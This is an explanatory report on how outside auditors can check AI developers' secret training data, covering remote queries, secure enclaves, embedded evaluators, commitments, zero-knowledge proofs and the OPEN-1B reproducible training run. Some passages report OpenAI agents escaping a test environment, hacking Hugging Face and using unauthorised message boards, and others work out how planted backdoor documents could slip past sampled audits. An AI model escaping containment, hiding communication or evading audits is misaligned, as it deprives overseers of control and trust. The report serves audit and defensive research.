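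Even a fully cooperative start-up can't give the auditor access to the model's internal workings, because the model's developer controls them. The auditor needs this access to look for patterns like those Wang and colleagues found inside GPT-4o, which distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before ordinary tests showed anything wrong.

If the chatbot counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, European law will let the certifying body inspect its training data from August 2028, when the high-risk rules start to apply to such products. But Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The start-up therefore has a reason to launch before that date and avoid significant design changes afterward.

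The hospital can act sooner by refusing to buy the chatbot unless the start-up gets the clinic's consent and lets an auditor read the examples. The start-up would probably agree, because it needs its first hospital far more than OpenAI needs any one customer. The purchase contract can't secure access to the base model's data, because the start-up has never had that data.

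## Querying a closed dataset: the EleutherAI and OpenMined demonstration

An auditor who wants to search a base model's training data has to go to the developer that holds it. The developer can run the search itself and send back the answer without handing over the data. EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind the Pile, tried this with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for studying data its owner won't release. They published example code in October 2024.

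### How the demonstration worked

The evaluator wanted to know whether a dataset contained text about three organisms: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza viruses, and RSV, a common respiratory virus. These stood in for more dangerous pathogens. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the procedure, which used the group's free software library, PySyft:

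1. EleutherAI kept the data, more than 200,000 documents, on its own computers.
2. The evaluator received mock data, which had the same fields and format as the real documents but invented contents.
3. The evaluator wrote a search program in Python and tested it on the mock data until it ran correctly.
4. The evaluator submitted the program to EleutherAI, whose staff could approve it or ask for changes.
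5. EleutherAI ran the approved program on the real data.
6. The program flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI's staff inspected them and released only a summary to the evaluator.

The program ranked documents by a standard score called TF-IDF. For each search term, TF-IDF multiplies the number of times the term occurs in a document by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the term. A document scores highly if a search term appears often in it and in few other documents.

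| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The evaluator concluded that the data contained text about the organisms, which was all the search had to establish. The search would have been poor evidence that a filter had removed everything dangerous, because it missed about two in five of the relevant documents on the two viruses. Many of the missed documents were about commercial products and reagents. OpenMined suggests that an owner could release a few samples in such cases so the evaluator can see what went wrong.

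The organisers could calculate these percentages only because they already knew which documents were relevant. Nobody would know this for a real developer's data, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure how well a search works before they submit it. An auditor could do this by testing the search on public papers on the same subject.

### What was real and what was staged

The evaluator got an answer from documents it couldn't read, but the data was a stand-in. EleutherAI had combined parts of two public datasets with a non-public dataset from the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). The non-public dataset was unusually rich in text about the three organisms. Neither EleutherAI nor OpenMined names a model trained on the combined data. In the example code, OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), the data owner is a fictional AI lab. The lab runs one server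 with mock data for outsiders and another with the real data inside its own network, and an employee passes approved results from the second to the first.

No company risked a trade secret in the demonstration, and EleutherAI had no reason to refuse an awkward question. The results show that the software works, but they don't show that a developer with something to hide would agree to use it.

The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the program unchanged on the promised data. EleutherAI lists this as an unsolved problem. Proving that the model was trained on that data is a separate problem that requires records from the training run.

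### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer, built so that even the computer's owner can't see what happens inside. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. It also signs a fingerprint of the running software with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Two organisations that distrust each other can both read a program, check that the fingerprint matches it, and only then send in their data. The enclave runs the program, releases the result they agreed on, and shuts down.

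OpenMined first tested this for AI evaluation in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the participants used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the program.

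A later test, in 2026, used real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each ran unpublished prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. The enclave hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

The evaluators still had to trust Google in some respects. They could not inspect all of its code, because rewriting it with public components would have been too much work. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the report identifying the software that was running. AVERI knew it couldn't inspect some of the code and accepted the arrangement. An auditor who suspected a developer of cheating would want someone other than the developer to supply the hardware.

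An enclave could in principle hold a dataset instead of a model, but nobody seems to have used one to search a leading developer's training data. Doing so would keep the auditor's queries private, whereas in the EleutherAI procedure the owner reads every query and so learns what the auditor suspects. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators need confidentiality as much as model owners do, and that existing arrangements mostly neglect this need.

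But an owner will hesitate to run a program it can't read. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its program, while software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The owner could then see that a program counts the documents containing a phrase and returns one number, without seeing the phrase.

### How a few counts can reveal the mixture

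An auditor can uncover a secret even from single numbers by collecting enough of them. Suppose a developer has a million documents, a mix of web pages, biology papers and computer code in secret proportions. The auditor measures how often two search terms occur in public samples of each kind, then asks the developer for the count for each term and the total number of documents.

| | Web pages | Biology papers | Code files | Developer's answer |
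|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain "influenza" | 0.2% | 4% | 0% | 3,600 |
| Contain "print(" | 1% | 0% | 60% | 98,000 |
| All documents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

If *w*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of web pages, biology papers and code files, the answers give three equations:

0.002*w* + 0.04*b* = 3,600

0.01*w* + 0.6*c* = 98,000

*w* + *b* + *c* = 1,000,000

The only solution is 800,000 web pages, 50,000 biology papers and 150,000 code files. The auditor now knows the mixture is 80% web, 5% biology and 15% code, even though the question about influenza looked like an ordinary safety check.

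A real dataset has many more sources, and the auditor would need at least as many suitable counts as sources. The estimate would also be rougher, because the developer's filters change how often words occur, and the counts don't show whether the developer trained on some documents several times. Even a rough estimate would be useful to a rival.

Differential privacy, the usual protection for sensitive statistics, adds random noise to the answer to each query. The noise must be large enough that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The owner also sets a "privacy budget", a limit on the total ε across all queries, and stops answering once the researchers reach it. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* reports that four outside researchers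 studied logs from DailyMotion and LinkedIn under such a budget.

That works well for people's records, but it protects the wrong thing here. With ε = 0.1, a count is typically off by about ten documents. An error of that size in the influenza count would change the estimated share of biology papers by only about 0.03 percentage points, so a rival could still learn the mixture. But the same noise would prevent an auditor from telling whether one leaked test question was in the data, or a copyright plaintiff from telling whether one novel was.

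A better way to protect a mixture is to give less precise answers. The developer could say only whether more than 100 documents match, which is enough for many safety questions. The auditor must not choose the threshold for each query, because twenty yes-or-no answers would then be enough to find any count up to a million. The developer should also review the queries together, since no single query reveals the mixture.

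### Agreements, reading rooms and government testers

Most of this setup is unnecessary if the developer trusts the auditor. A non-disclosure agreement is cheap and lets the auditor read freely, but the developer can only sue after a leak, not prevent one. A supervised reading room, like the one where the publishers' experts searched OpenAI's data, makes copying harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors work either on site or on company devices that the developer monitors. It also proposes giving them internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, which a keyword search would not replace.

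People who can read the documents also notice things they hadn't thought to search for, but this access is hard to arrange. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) observes that outside research on private systems usually requires a long legal agreement, a secure room or strict limits on the questions. Remote queries should be easier to repeat, though the 28 minutes of approvals in the 2024 test suggest that people would slow them down more than computers would.

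Government institutes start out more trusted than other assessors, and several developers already work with them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. OpenAI also said, in a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model, though this gave them access to the model and not to its training data.

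A developer can also withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British institute for testing in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the US government's reviews cover training data.

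### Which outsiders have seen training information?

There seems to be no public case of an outside safety evaluator searching a leading model's pretraining data. In the second half of 2026, though, developers began letting evaluators work in their offices, and some of these evaluators may see parts of the training process.

The first such visit followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They wrote that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*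 (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, but that this fell outside the agreed scope.

| Evaluator and developer | Terms | Training information |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August | Three people, six days on site, seven agreed questions | About 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, mostly from one week; no datasets mentioned |
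| METR at Anthropic, from October | "Employee-like access"; METR publishes its risk assessments | Possibly some, since Anthropic gives evaluators information it considers too sensitive to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months, limited access; Apollo may describe the limits publicly | "One part of one model's training", according to Apollo |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks on site | Probably little, because it is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |

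Apollo Research has the best claim to be auditing training. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group will examine whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting human control. For that, Apollo needs the tasks, the grading instructions and the model's attempts more than it needs the pretraining web pages.

In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls his account a mischaracterisation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) had already described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The dispute is only days old, and the public can't see the agreement, so it is hard to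 say who is right.

### Does a promise of secrecy answer the objection?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) comes close to conceding that trade secrecy doesn't rule out confidential access. It gives training information as an example of what the company can't publish because it is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions.

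That deals with the competitive motive as long as leaks are rare. Rules on auditors' later jobs also help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its terms. None of these programmes has shown any public sign of a leak, but most are a few weeks old, so this is weak evidence that leaks are rare.

Even with remote queries, developers have a liability motive to keep their data closed, since a court can still order the auditor to hand over notes. Remote queries may even increase the developer's legal risk, because a well-run system logs every question and answer. A log entry showing that the data contained 40,000 books from Library Genesis would greatly help a plaintiff.

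But the developer's risk in answering depends on the query. A count of documents about enhancing viruses would do little to help a novelist's copyright suit. A developer that fears only such suits should therefore allow queries about hazards, even if it resists queries about sources. If it refuses both, even when the answers are imprecise and the auditor has promised secrecy, concerns about copyright and competition don't explain the refusal well. The developer may not want to learn, or let others learn, that its filter failed.

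The owner's right to approve queries is the weakest part of the EleutherAI procedure. The owner could block a search before it ran, or inspect the results and withhold any that were embarrassing. The owner needs some check, because a program could otherwise copy out the data. The two sides could agree in advance that the owner may refuse a query only if the answer would reveal a specific secret, with an independent expert to settle disputes. The auditor should also be free to publish the number of refusals. Apollo negotiated a similar right to describe the limits of its work, without which the public might not have heard about the dispute with OpenAI.

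### Who should appoint and pay auditors?

Developers currently tend to choose their own auditors. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see and no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That could train many auditors quickly, but a firm with so much at stake in a partnership may find it hard to report bad findings.

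Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR and Redwood went further and took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation. This protects their independence, but someone else has to fund the work, and a small nonprofit can't audit every developer for free. A developer can also still invite only the auditors it likes.

AI audits could instead follow the example of bank supervision. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, relays a suggestion to copy the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in New York. Banks can't choose or dismiss these examiners. An AI version would need a law and expert staff, and the EU's AI Office already struggles to find enough experts.

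As a compromise, developers could pay a fee into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. Private groups could then audit a company without depending on it. The public body would also have to be independent of the developers and have a rule for auditors who have worked for one of them. In the US, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would require audits of the leading companies, so Congress may have to choose between these arrangements.

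Whoever appoints the auditor should also decide how many queries the auditor may run and how much computing power they get. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, more queries and computing power helped most when auditors were measuring a model's bias, while access to the model's internal workings was decisive for detecting faked answers. The experiments did not test access to training data, but an auditor who may search trillions of words and is limited to ten queries would probably use most of them on search terms that turn out to be wrong.

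## Proving what a model was trained on: commitments and the OPEN-1B training run

An auditor who searches a developer's dataset, whether in a supervised room or through secure remote queries, has to trust that the developer trained the model on that dataset. Suppose a developer deletes 2,000 papers on enhancing viruses from its files the week before an audit. The auditor's search won't find them, even though the model learned from them months earlier. Deleting files would also hide abuse images, leaked test questions or a pirate library.

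To rule this out, the auditor needs a record from the time of training that the developer can't alter later, and a way to check that the model was trained on the data in that record.

### Locking the data in place

A cryptographic commitment provides the record. The developer hashes its whole dataset into one short fingerprint, then publishes the fingerprint or deposits it with a third party. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the developer can't change the data after that, but it can later reveal chosen parts and prove that they match the fingerprint.

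To open one part without the rest, the developer needs a structure called a Merkle tree. It hashes each document to get a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single fingerprint is left. The developer can then prove that a particular document belongs to a set of a billion by revealing that document and about 30 fingerprints.

A developer preparing for an audit could proceed in this order:

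1. Before training, it commits to the data, the code and settings, and the model's starting weights.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate stages, and commits to each one.
3. After training, it commits to the final weights and seals the whole record.
4. Only then does the auditor choose at random which parts to check.

If the developer knew which parts of the record the auditor would check, it could falsify the rest before sealing it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes choosing the parts with random numbers that a public source issues after the record is sealed, so that neither side can influence the choice.

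Plain fingerprints can reveal which documents a model was trained on. If a developer published one for every document, a novelist could hash the exact text of her book and look for a match, and a rival could do the same with an unusual archive. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number, called a salt, to each document before hashing it.

A commitment proves very little by itself, because a developer could commit to a clean dataset and then train on a different one.

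### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed an early method for connecting a dataset to a model. The developer hands over a "training transcript" containing the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The auditor could simply repeat the whole training run, but a regulator that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together. Choi and colleagues suggest cheaper tests:

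1. The auditor recomputes the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The developer has to calculate the seed from the fingerprints of all the documents. If it swaps even one document in its report, the seed changes, and the checkpoints no longer fit the starting weights and order that the new seed produces.
2. The auditor tests what each checkpoint remembers. A language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and then the effect fades. The test takes the model's average error on text it has never seen and subtracts its error on a given document. The result should jump at the first checkpoint after the developer claims to have used that document.
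3. The auditor looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints and retrains the model on those segments to see whether the results agree.

The first two tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original run if the auditor samples 1% of the data. Retraining takes additional computation.

Most of the experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The tests detected invented checkpoints, two separate training runs that were joined and reported as one, and some data that the developer claimed to have used but had skipped.

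Undisclosed data, which would worry the auditor of the virus papers, is harder to detect. The memory test fails because the auditor can't test documents they don't know about. When the developer secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, retraining exposed it. But a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection, and Choi and colleagues say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

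Another weakness of retraining is that it never produces exactly the same weights twice, so the auditor has to accept small differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* points out that cheats can exploit this tolerance to forge records for an earlier scheme of the same kind.

The method requires the developer to trust the auditor with its data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead give the auditor only fingerprints of these files and supply the files themselves on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

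### Proving a statement without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a computation produced a particular answer, without revealing the private data it used. The developer writes the computation as a large set of equations that the hidden values must satisfy. Random challenges then test the equations, and a false value will almost certainly fail.

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) used such proofs for audits and presented this as a way to resolve the conflict between trade secrets and transparency. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then send any question that a program can answer, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it ran the program on the committed data.

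They tested the method on small image classifiers and a system that recommends films:

| Audit | Data | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does any training image resemble a copyright holder's picture? | 1,020 photographs of flowers | $108 |
| Does the system rank a film lower than it should? | About 900,000 film ratings | $0.42 to $10.59, depending on precision |
| How would recommendations change if the training had been different? | The same ratings | $8,456 |

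The copyright audit cost about 10 cents an image. At that rate, checking the 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B would cost about $600 million, not counting the cost of proving that a model had trained on them. Proofs have become cheaper since 2024, so this is only a rough estimate.

Proving training takes much more computation for language models. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to the model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

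That might be practical for a small fine-tuner. A start-up that trains on 6,000 examples three times, 16 at a time, takes 1,125 steps. Proving them all would take 38 to 75 hours on one data-centre chip, if the reported time holds for batches of that size. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that hides the examples but shows that every one came from a permitted set. A start-up that fine-tunes through another company's online service would need that company to produce the proof.

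Proving a pretraining run is not yet feasible. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an estimate that existing techniques increase the computation needed for training about 500,000-fold. At that rate, proving a one-month run would take more than 40,000 years on the same machines.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by proving how well a finished model scores on text that the auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. An auditor could use this method to check a claimed safety score. The proof reveals little about the training data, though, because a model can score well on a passage without having trained on it.

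### OPEN-1B, a run that outsiders can repeat exactly

In September 2026, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues took a different approach in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a language model so that anyone can repeat any training step and get a bit-for-bit identical result. The auditor therefore no longer needs to allow a margin of error that the developer could exploit.

Ordinary training can't be repeated exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and does the same after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.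 Over billions of sums, the differences build up, so two runs of the same training produce different results even when both are done honestly.

Chips also differ in how often they round when multiplying and adding, how they treat numbers very close to zero, and how they generate random numbers. The team wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every machine handle each of these the same way. The team also fixed the order of the documents so that it stays the same regardless of how many chips are used.

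The model has 1.61 billion parameters. The team trained it on 400 billion tokens, of which about 80% came from web pages and the rest from code, mathematics and science. The run took 80,957 steps on 48 Nvidia H100 chips over 29.5 days. At every step the system recorded a fingerprint of the data batch, the weights and the rest of the training state. The team published the dataset, the training code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

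To check a step, an auditor:

1. loads a checkpoint from before it;
2. rebuilds the exact batch from the published data and the seed;
3. does the work of all 48 chips one after another, adding up the results in the same order as the original cluster;
4. compares the fingerprint of the result with the published one.

An auditor can replay a training step on consumer graphics cards, ordinary processors and Apple computers. Judging by the training speed, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step, and a laptop would need far longer. To check a step between two checkpoints, the auditor presumably also has to replay the steps since the earlier checkpoint. Nobody could replay the whole run on one of these machines in a reasonable time, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps.

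The run provided some evidence that the method works. When engineering problems forced the team to restart from earlier checkpoints, it used the fingerprints of the repeated steps to confirm that each restart was exact.

Exact repeatability made training about five times slower than with standard, optimised software, and on the full cluster the fingerprints took up another fifth of the time. To recover some speed, the team did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which left the model somewhat worse at predicting text than a 16-bit version trained on the same data.

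OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo had trained on ten times as much text, so the gap doesn't measure how much repeatability reduces quality.

Gensyn, the company behind OPEN-1B, has a commercial interest in these methods. *Verde* describes Gensyn's plan for a market in which anyone can rent out computing power. Such a market requires a way to check the work of untrusted suppliers. RepOps is also proprietary, so an auditor relies on the developer's own software for the check unless somebody writes an independent version.

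### What would carry over to a secret dataset?

OPEN-1B publishes all of its data, so its auditors don't have to keep anything secret. A developer with a secret dataset could still publish salted fingerprints and make its training repeatable. But it couldn't use volunteers to replay training steps, because a computer replaying a step has to hold the data for that step.

A confidentiality agreement would solve part of the problem, but an auditor who replayed 300 steps of a run like OPEN-1B would still handle about 1.4 billion tokens. A random sample of that size, though only 0.35% of the data, would reveal the proportions of the mixture quite precisely. The developer would be better protected if the replay ran on an isolated machine that reported only whether the fingerprints matched. The auditor would need good reason to trust that machine, since it could be programmed to report a match every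 time.

Auditing a secret dataset might not require OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown, most of which comes from making very different machines produce the same results. If the auditor uses the same kind of chips as the developer, training only has to repeat exactly on that hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. One common way of dividing a large model among chips would add considerably more overhead until somebody writes better software for it.

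One proposal would combine this kind of repeatability with zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen steps, so that the auditor sees neither the data nor the model's design. Devices on the cluster's network would record fingerprints of the traffic, because a developer could otherwise invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. Nobody has built this system, but its overhead for the developer is estimated at 2% to 10%, and a working prototype is estimated to be about three years away.

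### How many steps should an auditor check?

Suppose an auditor divides a training run into 10,000 blocks of data, checks 300 of them at random, and always recognises a false block. If *N* is the number of blocks, *k* the number of false ones and *s* the number checked, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. When *k* is small compared with *N*, this is close to 1 − (1 − *s*/*N*)^*k*.

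| False blocks out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

A developer that falsified 1% of the blocks would therefore probably get caught. If only one block were false, the auditor would have to check 9,500 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Some of the worst risks depend on very little data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Documents in the OPEN-1B mix average 1,356 tokens, so 250 of them would fill about 7% of one training step. If a dishonest employee put them all into one of the run's 80,957 steps, an auditor who checked 300 steps would have a 0.4% chance of finding them.

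Spreading the documents out would be riskier for the employee. With one document in each of 250 steps, the auditor's chance of detecting them rises to about 60%, because in a bit-for-bit check a single extra document changes the fingerprint of its step. Under the older method, one document would fall within the margin of error. Putting them all in one step also has a drawback, because later training on clean data can weaken a planted behaviour, but the employee could choose a step near the end.

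An auditor can try to improve the odds by checking suspicious steps more often. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia and colleagues rank the steps of a fine-tuning run by sudden changes in the model's error and by the size of each update, then check more of the top-ranked steps. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps in which the researchers had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 in which they had skipped the update. The ranking cut audit time by 49% to 67% when it worked. When it failed, the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks, and an auditor can't know in advance which kind of cheating to expect.

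If the dataset is secret, the only sure way to catch a single false training step is to check every step. That would take at least as much computing power as the original run, which a government might accept for a few very capable models but not for every release.

### What a perfect match proves

If every step matches, the auditor knows that the developer trained the model on the stated data, in the stated order, with the stated code. The model may still be dangerous. If a developer had committed to the images that LAION-5B links to and then trained on exactly those images, every check would have passed even though they included abuse images.

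The same goes for text that an outsider plants on a website. The developer collects it unknowingly and commits to it truthfully, so no block is false. *ReplayAudit* excludes such attacks from its scope, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list them as one of the main limitations of their own method. A pirated novel also has a valid fingerprint. An auditor therefore still has to search the data, but the proof means the search results apply to the model people use.

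The proofs also leave out reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't work for it because the developer can't commit to answers the model hasn't written yet, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' method doesn't cover it yet. Since reinforcement learning can make a model misaligned, a proof that covers only pretraining could miss the stage that caused the misalignment.

### Why developers might still decline

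Developers have a good reason to refuse a full proof today, because they would have to change how they train and store a great deal of data. Saving the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model at just 100 steps takes 81 terabytes.

Trade secrecy is a weaker reason, because zero-knowledge proofs can keep the data from everyone, including the auditor. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' version still reveals the model's architecture, which leading developers often keep secret, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would hide the architecture too.

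These proofs don't help a developer that fears lawsuits, because they hide the data but still reveal the answer to the auditor's question. Proof that a novel is in the training set would be better evidence than an ordinary search result, since the developer could hardly dispute it. A company such as Bria AI, which says it trains only on licensed images, might welcome the chance to prove that a particular work is not in its training set. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a developer may refuse an audit whose answer would give away its data, and a developer that expects the answer to be legally costly has at least as much reason to refuse.

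A developer could take the first step now by depositing a salted fingerprint of its training data with a third party before each run. This costs little and would let an auditor confirm years later that the files it receives are the ones the developer had at the time, though not that the developer trained on them. A rival would learn nothing from the fingerprint, so trade secrecy is no reason to refuse. A developer worried about liability might still refuse, because the fingerprint would also help a court establish that somebody had since removed a pirate library from the files.
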